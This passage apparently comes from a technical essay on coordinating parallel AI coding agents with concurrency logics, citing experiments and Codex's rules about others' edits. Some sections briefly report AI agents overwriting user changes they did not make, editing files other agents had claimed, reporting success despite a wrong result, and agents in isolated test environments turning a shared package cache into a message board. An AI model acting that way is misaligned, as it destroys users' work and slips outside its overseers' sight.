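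Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, tested what happens when such copies are merged. They took 12 helper functions from Django, a large Python web framework, and used a script to change each helper's interface by renaming it, adding a required argument or changing what it returns. Meanwhile GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old version. Git merged the two changes without detecting a conflict. Xia and colleagues counted a failure only if a test passed with each change alone and failed with both, which happened in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received a short message describing the other change, 89 of the 108 runs succeeded.

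These tasks forced the agent to use a helper that was changing. Xia and colleagues also tried 417 pairs of changes that Django's developers had accepted, and found interference in only 1 of 834 runs. Their first grading had shown much more because it ran both tasks' tests on the merged code but only one task's tests on each separate change, so it counted some failures that a single change had caused by itself. The low rate may not hold for new work, because the developers may have made the accepted changes compatible during review.

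### The canary trace

Lyu and colleagues recorded a case in which the agents' writes were separate throughout. The agents worked on a cluster running Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of servers. A Kubernetes deployment specifies a program to run and the packaged file, called an image, that contains it. A faulty update had left three deployments, including one called geo, with the wrong image. Agent A had to find and repair every affected deployment. Agent B had to prepare a canary for geo, meaning a second deployment with the same image as geo that would later take a small part of the live traffic.

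1. Agent A lists the deployments and finds three with the wrong image.
2. At 4.5 seconds, agent B reads geo's image, which is still the wrong one.
3. At 6.1 seconds, agent B creates the deployment geo-canary with that image.
4. At 8.2 seconds, agent A repairs the three deployments it found.
5. Agent A lists the deployments again to check its work. The canary appears in the list, but A judges it to be outside the incident.
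6. Both agents report success.

The canary has the wrong image, and no serial order of the two tasks gives this result. If agent A had gone first, agent B would have copied the repaired image. If agent B had gone first, agent A would have found four wrong deployments and repaired them all. The failure is silent because the canary starts with no running copies and causes no trouble until someone sends traffic to it.

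Agent A changed only existing deployments and agent B only created a new one, so a rule requiring separate writes allows everything they did. Worktrees would not help, since a live cluster has no separate copy for each agent.

Permission shares would show the conflict on both sides. Agent B's canary depends on geo's image, so B needs a share of the permission on it, and Agent A needs full permission to repair it. A's repair depends on the list of deployments being complete, so A needs a share of the permission on the list, and B needs full permission to add a deployment. Shares of the three deployments A found would not be enough, because the problem came from the addition of a fourth. A's search for calls to `charge` had the same weakness.

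### Locks, retries and notifications

A system can enforce shares at run time with locks. Many agents may hold a read lock on the same thing, but a write lock excludes everyone else. In the standard scheme, two-phase locking, an agent in effect keeps its locks until it has finished. Optimistic control instead lets agents work without locks. Before an agent's work takes effect, the system checks whether anything the agent read has changed, and if so the agent starts again.

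Lyu and colleagues compared both with their own system, CoAgent, in which the runtime notifies an agent of relevant changes and leaves the agent to repair its work. They took five tasks from a simulated office and five from a suite of cluster incidents, and wrote a second task to interfere with each one. They ran each pair ten times with each method, using the low-cost model DeepSeek v4 flash. A trial passed if its result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

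Without coordination, the agents had a pass rate of 13%. Locking and retrying raised it sharply, and CoAgent came within about 5 percentage points of the pass rate from running the agents one after another. The methods differed greatly in cost.

| Method | Speed on the ten workloads (serial = 1) | Tokens (serial = 1) | Time for the canary case | Canary's image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 1 | 1 | 50.2 s | right |
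| No coordination | about 1.5 | near 1 | 31.8 s | wrong |
| Locking | 1.04 | substantially more | 53.1 s | right |
| Optimistic retry | 0.93 | 1.83 | 63.7 s | right |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | 32.8 s | right |

In the canary case, locking lost time to a deadlock. Agent A's read lock on the list kept agent B from creating the canary, and B's read lock on geo kept A from repairing it. After about 16 seconds the system cancelled B's work, A finished, and B started over. With optimistic retry, B had begun by listing the whole cluster, so each of A's three repairs changed something B had read. B failed the check at the end and discarded about 32 seconds of work, although only the canary's image was wrong.

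CoAgent fixes the agents' order at launch, here A before B. When agent A repaired geo, the system notified agent B of the new image. B judged that only one setting of the canary depended on the image and corrected that setting 6.4 seconds after A's write.

Without the order, notifications could keep agents correcting their work forever. Suppose one agent must set x to half of y while another sets y to half of x. If each is notified of the other's changes, every correction prompts another. In CoAgent, notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones, so the second agent corrects its value once and finishes. When writes to the same object arrive in the wrong order, the system undoes the later agent's write where necessary and applies both in the right order. It delays irreversible actions, such as payments, until all earlier agents have finished.

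Lyu and colleagues prove that the result matches the order fixed at launch, under three assumptions. The first is that each agent would succeed at its task if it ran alone. The second is that every action goes through a tool that declares what it reads and writes, and that each agent handles any notification before acting again. The third is that a notified agent correctly judges whether the change affects its plan, and redoes exactly the operations that depended on the old value.

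Software can enforce most of the declarations, but someone has to write them, because an ordinary command line doesn't record what a command reads. CoAgent uses another agent to write tools with declarations as needed, and had built 25 by the end of 71 cluster tasks. Agents using these tools completed 63 of the tasks, while an agent using the command line completed 45.

The assumption about judgement is weaker. In 5 of 100 trials an agent received the notification and misjudged whether it mattered. The proof doesn't cover such runs, so CoAgent's guarantee in any run depends on a model's judgement. A proof with shares excludes the interference beforehand. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer mistakes, but they didn't test any on these workloads. That rate may be acceptable for a calendar entry that someone will look at anyway, but the wrong canary image would go unnoticed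 until it received traffic.

### Hidden dependencies in a plan

Even when dependent tasks run in the right order, we still need to know what they read. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) shows this with a change to Django that programmers had already made by hand. The change removed the argument providing_args from Signal, a component that lets one part of a program alert others to an event. In the plan, one agent first removed the argument and the stored value behind it. Three more agents then worked in parallel, each correcting the callers in its own part of Django and their tests.

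The plan had missed two dependencies. First, two of the parallel agents changed the same test file. The merge raised no error, but one agent's test setup replaced the other's, so some tests passed without testing what they should. Second, one of the parallel agents was responsible for code that read the stored value of providing_args when reporting debugging information. That agent started after the value was gone, so the order was right, but neither the plan nor the agent accounted for the read. The final test run failed.

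Mraz and colleagues ran the plan five times in each arrangement, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents succeeded when they worked on one task at a time. When they followed the parallel plan, they took about 40% less time but produced errors. The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planning model, which identified the missing dependencies and put the conflicting tasks in order. The repaired plan succeeded with both models and ran 1.23 times as fast as the sequential one, using about the same number of tokens.

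This is a single refactoring, and the planner could learn from a run that had failed. For a task nobody has tried, it would have to find the dependencies in advance. In another of their tasks, a small bug fix, the instructions already contained the dependencies that mattered. There the agents finished up to 2.4 times as fast in parallel, even without coordination, and repaired earlier mistakes themselves.

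Mraz and colleagues borrow the term footprint from separation logic and apply it to everything an agent reads or writes, including its own context. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes, which is the same condition as for shares. Since an agent's reads aren't known before it starts, they propose recording everything it observes through its tool calls. They leave open whether to record files, functions or interfaces, because too coarse a record would produce false conflicts.

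### What to protect when agents read everything

Agents read far more than they use. If each read took a share and held it until the agent finished, almost any write by another agent would have to wait, and running agents in parallel would gain little. Locking in the comparison by Lyu and colleagues came close to this, with a speed of 1.04. But those workloads were chosen to conflict, so we can't tell from them how much harmless work such long-held shares would delay.

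*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) included harmless work in its test, which used 30 pairs of features for Python projects. An existing benchmark labels half of the pairs as conflicting. A model declared in advance what each feature would touch, and the system ran the two features one after the other if their declarations overlapped. The results below come from three runs of each pair.

| | Runs in which both features worked | Harmless runs done one after the other |
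|---|---|---|
| Both agents in parallel | 21 of 90 | 0 of 45 |
| One after the other if declarations overlap | 45 of 90 | 42 of 45 |
| Always one after the other | 45 of 90 | 45 of 45 |

The declarations prevented as much interference as running the agents one at a time, but mostly by making them run one at a time. They covered only the planned changes and their dependencies, so declarations that protected everything the agents read would be broader still. Nikolaev also tried a version that reserved less at the start. It ran the agents one after the other in only 6 of the 45 harmless cases, but it stopped 46 of the 90 runs because an agent tried to edit something outside its declaration. In 45 of those 46 runs, the declaration had named the right file but the wrong part of it.

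These results are strong evidence against protecting everything an agent reads, but much weaker evidence against using shares at all, partly because shares never make readers wait for each other. Ten agents can review the same code at once, and Hall suggests having several agents investigate while only one writes. The size of the protected piece matters too. Yang and colleagues compare locking a file with locking a single function, and function locks let two agents change different functions in one file. In the invented example, agent B needs a share only of the signature of `charge`, so another agent could make the body faster without touching what B depends on.

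The main difference from threads is that the programmer chooses a thread's shares in the proof. The proof includes a share of each cell the thread reads, which is seldom too much because the program reads only what it needs. The shares exist only in the proof, so they add no overhead when the program runs. But an agent reads to find out what it needs, and most of what it reads has no effect on the result, as with the editor in Khan's experiment. Zheng and colleagues similarly distinguish checking everything an agent has read from checking only the condition its action depends on.

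A task specification could therefore name the few things that must not change and give the agent a share of those. The agent would read everything else without protection. This would have prevented the failed invoice with little effort, since one signature is easy to name. It would not have helped with the debugging code in Django, where nobody knew of the dependency. For those cases a system could record all reads and, as CoAgent does, only notify the agent when something it read changes. A harmless change then takes the agent a moment to judge, and nobody has to wait. A notified agent will occasionally misjudge a change, but a dependency missing from the specification is unprotected every time.

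Even a well-chosen share can be stricter than the task requires. Agent A could add the currency to `charge` as an optional argument without breaking agent B's call, but nobody may change the signature at all while B holds a share of it.

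## State that is shared under rules

For its invoice, agent B needs only the call `charge(amount)` to keep working. If we treat the signature as the set of call forms the function accepts, B can tolerate anyone adding a form, provided nobody removes one. Much of what agents share is like this signature. Everyone may change it in limited ways, so it is neither private nor frozen.

Rely-guarantee reasoning suits state that is shared under rules, and concurrent separation logic suits private state. *A marriage of rely/guarantee and separation logic* (Vafeiadis and Parkinson, 2007) combines the two in a logic called RGSep.

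### Local state and a list of actions

RGSep divides the memory into a shared part, which every thread can access, and a local part for each thread. The rely and guarantee conditions describe only the shared part. The parallel rule is the one from rely-guarantee with * in place of "and", plus a check that the preconditions are stable. The * divides the local state between the threads but leaves the shared state whole, so the assertions for both threads can describe it. A new thread with its own counter keeps the counter in its local part, so the other threads' conditions no longer need c' = c.

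R and G are lists of actions. An action P ⇝ Q replaces a piece of shared state that satisfies P with one that satisfies Q and leaves the rest unchanged. The action x ↦ m ⇝ x ↦ n, with n ≥ m, lets the value at x rise but never fall. A list allows its actions to occur any number of times in any order, so it always meets Jones's requirement that two allowed changes in a row count as one allowed change.

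If P and Q describe different cells, the action moves ownership. A lock x that protects the cells described by J has two actions:

```
acquire:   x ↦ 0 * J   ⇝   x ↦ 1
release:   x ↦ 1       ⇝   x ↦ 0 * J
```

When a thread acquires the lock, J's cells leave the shared part and join the thread's local part.

To check that a statement about shared state is stable, the programmer goes through the rely one action at a time. If an action replaces a piece of state satisfying P with one satisfying Q, making this replacement in any state where the statement holds must leave the statement true. If no such state contains a piece satisfying P, the action can't happen and needs no check.

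### Deleting from a linked list

Vafeiadis and Parkinson's example is a set of numbers that many threads change at once. The program stores the set as a linked list, a chain of memory blocks (nodes) that each contain a number and the address of the next node. The numbers increase from −∞ in the first node to +∞ in the last.

Suppose the list contains 3, 7 and 9. Thread 1 wants to remove 7 and thread 2 wants to insert 8. Without any protection, this can happen:

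1. Thread 2 finds that 8 belongs between 7 and 9.
2. Thread 1 redirects the pointer in node 3 from node 7 to node 9.
3. Thread 2 makes node 7 point to a new node containing 8.

The list now contains only 3 and 9, so thread 2's insertion is lost. If thread 1 frees node 7 before step 3, thread 2 also writes into memory that may already have been reallocated.

The program prevents this with one lock per node. A thread moving along the list locks the next node before it unlocks the current one, as a climber always keeps one hand on the rope. This technique is called lock coupling. The threads may lock a node, unlock it, add a node or delete one. If node(x, u, n, t) means a node at address x that contains u, points to n and carries the lock of thread t, the last action is:

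```
delete:   node(x, u, n, t) * node(n, v, m, t)   ⇝   node(x, u, m, t)

          where v < +∞ and t is in the set T
```

Thread t must have locked two neighbouring nodes. Afterwards the first node points past the second, which has left the shared state and now belongs to thread t, so t can free it safely. The condition on v protects the end of the list.

The same four actions define both a thread's guarantee and its rely. T contains only that thread in the guarantee and all the other threads in the rely.

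While thread 2 inserts 8, it needs the statement "node 7 is in the list and carries thread 2's lock" to be stable. Another thread could delete node 7 only if the node carried that thread's lock, and only thread 2 can unlock it. Other threads may add or delete nodes in front of node 7, but this doesn't change node 7. So thread 1 waits, then deletes node 7, and the list contains 3, 8 and 9. Vafeiadis and Parkinson prove that the program never touches memory it shouldn't and always keeps the list in order.

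Their proof assumes that all threads see changes in the same order. Under C++'s release-acquire rules, threads may see them in different orders. Suppose x and y start at 0, one thread sets x to 1 and another sets y to 1. A third thread may read x = 1 and then y = 0, while a fourth reads y = 1 and then x = 0. Arlt and Vafeiadis (2026), in *RGSep under Release/Acquire Consistency*, proved that RGSep remains sound under these rules, though not under two slightly weaker sets. Their computer-checked proof doesn't yet allow actions that move cells from the shared part to a thread, so it doesn't cover the list above, where a thread frees the node it has deleted.

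### Splitting the right to act

A thread's rely and guarantee stay the same for as long as it runs. But many programs start new threads and later wait for them to finish, so the interference a thread must tolerate changes along the way. Dodds, Feng and colleagues (2009), in *Deny-Guarantee Reasoning*, use this program to show the difficulty:

```
x := 0
start thread 1:   if x = 1 then error;   x := 1
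start thread 2:   x := 2;   if x = 3 then error
wait for thread 1
x := 2
wait for thread 2
```

Neither error can happen, and x ends at 2, because thread 1 has finished before the main thread's last write and thread 2 writes only 2. But a single rely for the main thread must allow thread 1's write of 1, so the assertion x = 2 is never stable under that rely.

Deny-guarantee reasoning lets threads split, hand over and return the right to make a change, like a share of a memory cell. For each possible change, a thread is in one of four positions.

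| | Others may make the change | Others may not |
|---|---|---|
| This thread may | guarantee permission | full permission |
| This thread may not | no permission | deny permission |

A full permission to make a change can split into guarantee fractions or deny fractions. Every holder of a guarantee fraction may make the change. If the permission splits into deny fractions, nobody may make the change, and every holder can rely on that. In either case, fractions that add up to 1 recombine into the full permission.

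In the example, the main thread begins with full permission for every write to x. It splits "write 2" into two guarantee halves and "write 3" into two deny halves.

| Moment | Main thread has | Thread 1 has | Thread 2 has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both threads have started | half of "may write 2", half of "nobody writes 3" | all of "write 1" | half of "may write 2", half of "nobody writes 3" |
| Thread 1 has finished | the same, and all of "write 1" | – | the same |
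| Thread 2 has finished | everything | – | – |

The main thread also keeps full permission for all other values throughout. Thread 1's test is safe because x isn't 1 when the thread starts and nobody else can write 1. Once the main thread has the "write 1" permission back, the only value anyone else can write is 2, so the statement x = 2 is stable even while thread 2 is running. Dodds and colleagues also show that every rely-guarantee proof translates into a deny-guarantee proof.

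This suits a workplace where agents start and finish all day. Whoever starts an agent gives it some of their own permissions and gets them back when the agent finishes. If a developer joins after lunch, someone must hand over some of their permissions, so nobody else's assumptions fail without warning.

Deny permissions also solve the problem with `charge`. Each caller can hold a fraction of a deny permission against any change that stops `charge(amount)` from working. Agent A may add an optional currency argument at any time, because nobody holds a deny permission for that change. But A must collect every caller's fraction before making the currency compulsory.

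Later logics hide such rules inside a module. Dinsdale-Young, Dodds and colleagues (2010), in *Concurrent Abstract Predicates*, verify a lock whose users see only two statements: "x is a lock", which they may copy freely, and "I hold lock x", which only one thread can have at a time. Inside the module's proof, when a thread takes the lock, the sole right to unlock it moves from the shared state to that thread. The users' proofs don't depend on this, so a programmer can change how the lock works without redoing them. Similarly, one thread can control element 5 of a set and another element 6, although both threads walk through the linked list that holds them. Dinsdale-Young and colleagues call this a "fiction of disjointness". Iris, which Arlt and Vafeiadis describe as widely popular over the last decade, lets its users define new kinds of ownership by stating how the pieces combine, and a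 computer checks the proofs.

### A claimed file, a log and a task list

Agents often share work through files that an agent claims before editing, a log that every agent adds to, and a task list that each agent takes items from. RGSep's actions can describe all three. In the rules below, a is any agent in T, so the same rules again define one agent's guarantee and the others' rely.

```
Claimed file
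  claim:     holder ↦ nobody           ⇝   holder ↦ a
  write:     holder ↦ a * file ↦ v     ⇝   holder ↦ a * file ↦ w
  release:   holder ↦ a                ⇝   holder ↦ nobody

Append-only log
  append:    log ↦ s                   ⇝   log ↦ s, then a's message

Task list
  add:       emp                       ⇝   task ↦ open
  take:      task ↦ open               ⇝   task ↦ taken by a
  finish:    task ↦ taken by a         ⇝   task ↦ done
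```

| | Stable | Not stable |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed file | for the holder: "I hold the file" and "it contains what I last wrote" | for anyone else: "nobody holds the file" |
| Log | "entry 12 is B's message" | "no entry mentions charge.py" |
| Task list | "I have taken this task"; "that task is done" | "this task is open"; "no task is open", if agents may add tasks |

Since "nobody holds the file" isn't stable, checking for a claim and making one must be one indivisible step. The write action also lets other agents read a file halfway through a change. If that would do harm, claiming the file can move its contents out of the shared state, as acquiring a lock does.

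Agents can settle claims through a log, without a separate holder. Each agent first appends its claim and then reads the log, and the file belongs to whoever has the earliest entry for it. "The first claim on charge.py is A's" is stable because nobody can insert an entry before it. If two agents read before appending, both can conclude the file is free.

The task list needs the same care as the set in the linked list. Agents can own separate tasks in a single file, but only if the tool changes one entry at a time, atomically. If agents claim tasks by rewriting the whole file, one agent's update can overwrite another's, even when they claim different tasks.

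### Claims in practice

In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) built a workspace with file claims and a log. The agents edit the same files, and software merges simultaneous edits character by character so that none is lost, but the merged edits may still be incompatible. If two agents write conflicting versions of a function, for example, both stay in the file. An agent claims a file with a tool call, which fails if another agent already holds the file.

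In the main test, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had ten minutes to write a financial ledger of at least 15 files. Another instance of the same model then graded the code from 0 to 1 against a fixed list of criteria, without running it. Cho and Lee later executed the programs from a slightly different set of runs and tried ten functions, such as creating an account.

| Arrangement | Graded runs | Mean grade | Functions that worked, of 10 |
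|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 32 | 0.544 | 3.67 |
| Two agents working separately, merged afterwards | 12 | 0.456 | 1.00 |
| Two agents in a shared workspace | 11 | 0.575 | 4.91 |
| The same, with instructions to collaborate | 7 | 0.588 | 4.70 |
| The same, with claims and the log as well (AgentRoom) | 14 | 0.669 | 5.06 |

The gap between 0.456 and 0.669 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the merging was crude. When both agents had written the same file, the software kept the later version, so one agent's main server file silently replaced the other's. Git would have reported a conflict instead. The low grade therefore has more to do with lost updates than with working separately.

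The evidence that using claims helps is weaker. The rise from 0.588 to 0.669 could be due to chance, and when Cho and Lee ran the programs, a shared workspace alone did almost as well as the full system. AgentRoom's grade was 0.125 higher than a single agent's, but it used about twice the computation. The grade fell to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four. Larger groups sent many more messages, but Cho and Lee didn't test whether that caused the decline.

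In one run on a larger task, two agents claimed work through ordinary messages at the same moment. Neither noticed the conflict, and the result passed no tests. This was one of only two runs that used messages for claims, while all seven runs with the claim tool succeeded.

AgentRoom doesn't stop an agent from writing to a file that someone else has claimed. In one run with three agents, a single invalid line in one agent's file was blocking all the tests, so another agent corrected it and apologised in the log. Cho and Lee compared the logs of 65 runs with the files that had changed. On average, 11% of the changed files were unclaimed. Runs with at least one unclaimed change had a mean grade of 0.67, compared with 0.58 for runs with none. This suggests that some of these changes were useful, but it doesn't show that breaking the rules helps. It's also unclear from the records how often agents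 edited files that others had claimed.

### When the holder of a claim stops

In a run with four agents, one agent claimed transactions.ts after a minute and still hadn't created it almost five minutes later. Another agent wrote in the log that it would write the missing files itself so work could continue. The run ended with 65 of 66 tests passing.

The logics in this section don't rule out the first agent's failure, because their specifications, like Hoare's triples, allow a program never to finish. A thread that takes a lock and then stalls forever makes no forbidden change, and it never has to meet its postcondition because it never finishes. Threads that wait forever for the lock also meet their specifications. In deny-guarantee reasoning, a thread that never finishes never returns its permissions.

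An agent can stop while everyone else carries on, for example because it has used up its budget or is waiting for a person to answer a question. The rules for claimed files therefore need an action for taking over. One solution is a lease, a claim with a deadline d:

```
claim:       holder ↦ nobody     ⇝   holder ↦ (a, d)
renew:       holder ↦ (a, d)     ⇝   holder ↦ (a, later deadline)
take over:   holder ↦ (b, d)     ⇝   holder ↦ (a, new deadline),  if d has passed
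```

The holder can now rely only on "I hold the file or the deadline has passed". An agent may spend minutes generating an edit and send it after someone else has taken over. The system must therefore check who holds the file and save the edit in one step, as with version numbers. The deadline is hard to choose, because an agent that is still generating looks the same from outside as one that has stopped. A short deadline makes working agents lose their claims, and a long one makes the others wait.

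The new holder also can't assume that the shared state is in order. Suppose agent B locks the table of charges, enters its three sample charges and stops. The resource invariant, that the table is empty, is then false, and whoever takes over must restore it before doing anything else. Emptying a table is easy, but finishing or undoing someone else's half-completed change to forty files is much harder.

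### A store that agents didn't know they shared

Rules for shared state are useful only if someone knows which state is shared. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents one store of named values. Each agent's instructions described the store as part of its own workspace, and nothing mentioned other agents. Two agents each had half of one problem. In one run, agent 0 had to add up the digits of 861298 and agent 2 those of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither had the other's number. The other two agents had small problems of their own.

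With OpenAI's gpt-6-astra, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. Each saved its own sum (34 or 39) in the shared store, looked at the store again, found the other's sum and submitted 1326. When each agent had a private store, neither could find the other's sum, and joint success fell to 0 of 50. A second researcher, who built the experiment independently, got 47 and 0.

The result depended on one sentence in the instructions, "check your workspace again before submitting". In both versions of the experiment, an agent read another's entry in 50 of 50 runs with that sentence and in 1 of 50 without it. Without it, the agents still looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but not after their partner had written to it. The statement "the store has no entry for this" was no more stable than the same statement about a log.

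Models differed greatly in whether they saved anything. Gemini 3.7 Flash never did in 100 runs of the first version. In 493 of the 501 runs where a listing showed an entry by another agent, at least one agent read an entry that another had written. Abrahamsson and colleagues found no sign that the agents meant to communicate. Gpt-6-astra's agents saved their sums just as often when the store was private, as one would expect if they were keeping notes for themselves.

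The same run also contained a lost update. The two agents working on their own separate problems each saved an answer under the name eighth_term, one writing 52 and the other writing 77 five seconds later. When the first agent read its note back, it got 77. It noticed the error and submitted 52, but a longer calculation might be harder to recheck. In RGSep's terms, the agent treated its note as local state, which needs no stability check, but the note was shared.

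Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own store unless sharing is intended. When agents do share a store, they recommend separating the names the agents use and logging who wrote what. They cite a July 2026 incident in which agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI test environments found traces of one another in a shared cache of software packages. The agents turned the cache into a message board, and investigators counted about 1,200 agents on it. Whoever wrote those agents' tasks would probably have left the package cache off a list of shared state.

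## Writing assumptions and promises into an agent's task

Agent B's task is small enough that we can list everything it shares. Here is the whole specification in plain words, as whoever assigns the work might write it.

| Part | Agent B's task |
|---|---|
| At the start | `charge(amount)` works, and the invoice doesn't exist yet. The table of charges is empty unless someone holds its lock. |
| B owns | The files `billing/invoice.py` and `billing/test_invoice.py`. |
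| B may only read | Every other file in the repository. |
| Shared | The table of charges. Anyone may take its lock, use the table, and release the lock once the table is empty again. |
| What agent A, the developer and anyone else may do meanwhile | Edit any file except B's two, and add new ways to call `charge`. They may not take away `charge(amount)`. |
| What B promises at every step | To write only to its own two files, and to change the table only while it holds the lock. |
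| At the end | The invoice calls `charge` only as `charge(amount)`, and that call still works. The invoice has passed its tests, and B has released the lock. |

The version in symbols needs names for five parts of the state:

- inv is whatever is at the paths of B's two files, or "absent".
- code is every other file in the repository.
- forms is the set of ways to call `charge` that work, which depends on code.
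- lock is the actor who holds the lock on the table, or "nobody".
- table is the contents of the table of charges.

J stands for the resource invariant "if lock = nobody, then table is empty", and J' for the same statement about the state after a step. The sign ∈ means "is in".

```
P_B   inv = absent
      charge(amount) ∈ forms
      J

R_B   inv' = inv
      forms ⊆ forms'
      lock' = B exactly when lock = B
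      if lock = B, then table' = table
      if J, then J'

G_B   code' = code
      lock' = lock, or B takes the free lock, or B releases it
      if lock ≠ B, then table' = table
      if J, then J'

Q_B   every call to charge in inv has the form charge(amount)
      charge(amount) ∈ forms
      inv has passed its tests on some version of code
      J, and lock ≠ B
```

If R_B allows each of two successive changes, it allows their combined effect, as Jones required. The clause inv' = inv also forbids others to rename the folder billing/, because a rename would leave nothing at B's two paths.

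The third line of Q_B is weaker than "the tests pass" because that stronger statement isn't stable under R_B, which lets the developer edit any other file. A change to a date-formatting function, for example, could break the invoice's tests five minutes after B finishes. Such edits can't change a past test result, so that is all B can promise. To promise more, B would need a stricter rely that names everything the invoice uses.

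Q_B also has to stay true after B finishes, since the invoice runs every month, so the clause forms ⊆ forms' must hold for as long as the company uses the invoice.

### Checking B's task against A's

Agent A's task is to make the currency a required argument and correct the existing calls. Let old be the set of calls in code that pass no currency, excluding those in B's two files. A can't be responsible for those calls because it may not write to B's files.

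```
P_A   forms = {charge(amount)}
      J

R_A   forms' = forms
      old' ⊆ old
      the last three clauses of R_B, with A in place of B

G_A   inv' = inv
      forms' = forms, or forms' = {charge(amount, currency)}
      the last three clauses of G_B, with A in place of B

Q_A   forms = {charge(amount, currency)}
      old is empty
      J, and lock ≠ A
```

The parallel rule requires each agent's rely to include the other's guarantee and anything people outside the pair may do. The developer has promised nothing, so we can only assume that the developer's changes stay within both agents' relies.

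B's guarantee lies within A's rely. B does not change code, so forms and old stay the same. B takes the lock only when it is free and changes the table only while holding the lock, so it never changes the table while A has the lock. A's guarantee, however, falls outside B's rely in one respect.

| Clause of B's rely | What A's guarantee allows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| inv' = inv | A never writes to B's files | holds |
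| lock' = B exactly when lock = B | A takes only a free lock and releases only its own | holds |
| if lock = B, then table' = table | A changes the table only while A has the lock | holds |
| if J, then J' | the same clause | holds |
| forms ⊆ forms' | forms may change from {charge(amount)} to {charge(amount, currency)} | **fails** |

The final conditions conflict too. Q_A allows only the new form of the call, while Q_B requires the old one. No timing can satisfy both, so running the agents one after the other or in separate worktrees would not help unless the tasks change.

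One repair is to change A's task so that the currency is optional. The second clause of G_A becomes forms ⊆ forms', and Q_A requires only that charge(amount, currency) is in forms. All five clauses of B's rely then hold. But the company wanted the currency to be compulsory, and until it is, a call that omits it will charge in the default currency without raising an error. Making the currency compulsory becomes a separate task, which can start once the invoice also passes a currency.

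The other repair changes B's task, so that the invoice calls charge(amount, currency) from the start. P_B no longer mentions forms, Q_B requires the new form, and B's rely needs only this clause:

```
if charge(amount, currency) ∈ forms, then charge(amount, currency) ∈ forms'
```

A's original guarantee satisfies it, since A adds the new form and never removes it. But B can't run its tests until A has saved the new function, so if A gets stuck, B can't finish. The two can't end up waiting for each other, because A doesn't need anything from B to finish.

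### What OpenAI tells Codex about other people's changes

Companies already give coding agents assumptions and promises in ordinary English. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, receives standing instructions before the user's request. OpenAI keeps instructions for particular models in Codex's public repository and ships them with the tool. The forum post *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create* shows why such instructions are needed. It describes Codex repeatedly "cleaning up" by restoring files that the user had changed or moved while it was working.

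OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* includes a full set of instructions. Here are its rules about changes made by others, grouped by where they fit in a rely-guarantee specification.

| Instruction, in brief | Place in a specification |
|---|---|
| The working copy may already contain uncommitted changes. | Precondition, a very weak one |
| Never revert changes you did not make, unless the user asks. | Guarantee |
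| Leave unrelated changes alone when you edit or commit. | Guarantee |
| If the changes are in files you touched recently, read them and work with them. | Rely: others may change even these files |
| If the changes are in unrelated files, ignore them. | Rely: others may change any other file |
| Do not amend a commit (rewrite the last recorded version) unless the user asks. | Guarantee |
| If unexpected changes appear while you work, "STOP IMMEDIATELY" and ask. | Limit of the rely |
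| Never use commands that discard changes, unless the user asks. | Guarantee |

The guarantees are specific, and OpenAI names two of the forbidden git commands. The rely is less clear. If an agent finds a new edit in a file it changed a minute ago, two instructions seem to apply, one to work with the edit and the other to stop and ask.

OpenAI seems to have revised this part most. Diffchecker's *Old prompt (left), new prompt (right)* is an unsigned comparison of two later prompts. Under the older prompt, the agent stops after an unexpected change only if the change directly conflicts with its task. Under the newer one, it works with the change and asks only if the task has become impossible. Both have the same ban on reverting other people's changes. The newer prompt lacks the rule about amending commits, which OpenAI had added separately in *feat: clarify that gpt-5-codex should not amend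 commits unless requested*.

The strict wording is still in Tech Dev Notes' *prompts/gpt_5_codex_prompt.md*, a copy of a file from version 0.148.0-alpha.5 of the command-line tool. Two Codex agents running different models in one repository may therefore have different rely conditions.

With a looser rely, less of what an agent has read is stable, so the agent has to reread more. According to Vaughan (2026), Codex 0.147.0 doesn't track outside changes to files during a session or pass them on to the model, so a rule about unexpected changes takes effect only if the agent happens to look at the changed file again.

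Codex agents can also start helpers, so the writer of a task specification may be another agent. A copy of the tool's description of its "worker" helper, on the Chinese developer site CSDN, comes close to a small specification. Whoever starts a worker should give it ownership of particular files or responsibilities and tell it that others are working in the same code, that it must not revert their edits, and that it should adapt its own work to them. *Agent rules for git* (steipete, 2025), a developer's rules from the same period, gives the user sole ownership of the files that hold environment variables, which no agent may edit.

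None of these rules would have protected the invoice. Agent A doesn't revert or discard anything, and it never touches B's files. The closest rule is in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to its current models, which suggests telling the model to preserve the behaviour that callers depend on before it consolidates or removes code. But the suggested wording makes an exception when the task requires a change, and agent A's task does. The Codex rules protect other people's edits, but B needed protection for a fact that its own edit depended on.

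### Certificates for an agent's actions

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes a more formal method. For each tool, someone writes a precondition and a postcondition in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks proofs. When the model proposes an action, the software around the model refuses it if the precondition fails. Otherwise the software carries it out, checks the postcondition, and records a certificate. The certificates of successive actions form a chain.

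Koomullil names both logics as extensions for agents. With separation logic, an action's certificate would mention only the resources that the action reads and writes, and the frame rule would let it fit into a larger context. With rely-guarantee, each of several parallel tool calls would declare the changes it tolerates and what it promises the others. The proposal is at different stages of completion:

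| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Preconditions and postconditions for one action after another | Lean's kernel has checked the main theorem, which uses no axioms |
| Rely-guarantee for parallel tool calls | "Specified": Koomullil describes the proof obligation, but has no compiled Lean version |
| Separation logic for an action's resources | An outline, with no status of its own |

Neither logic is among the 22 types of certificate that Koomullil has compiled.

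The checked part assumes that nobody interferes. In Koomullil's sketch of the definition, a chain of actions is valid only if the state before each action equals the state after the previous one. If the developer changes any part of the modelled state between two of B's tool calls, B's chain becomes invalid, even if the change is harmless. A rely-guarantee version would replace "equals" with "differs only by changes in R", and the theorem would need a new proof.

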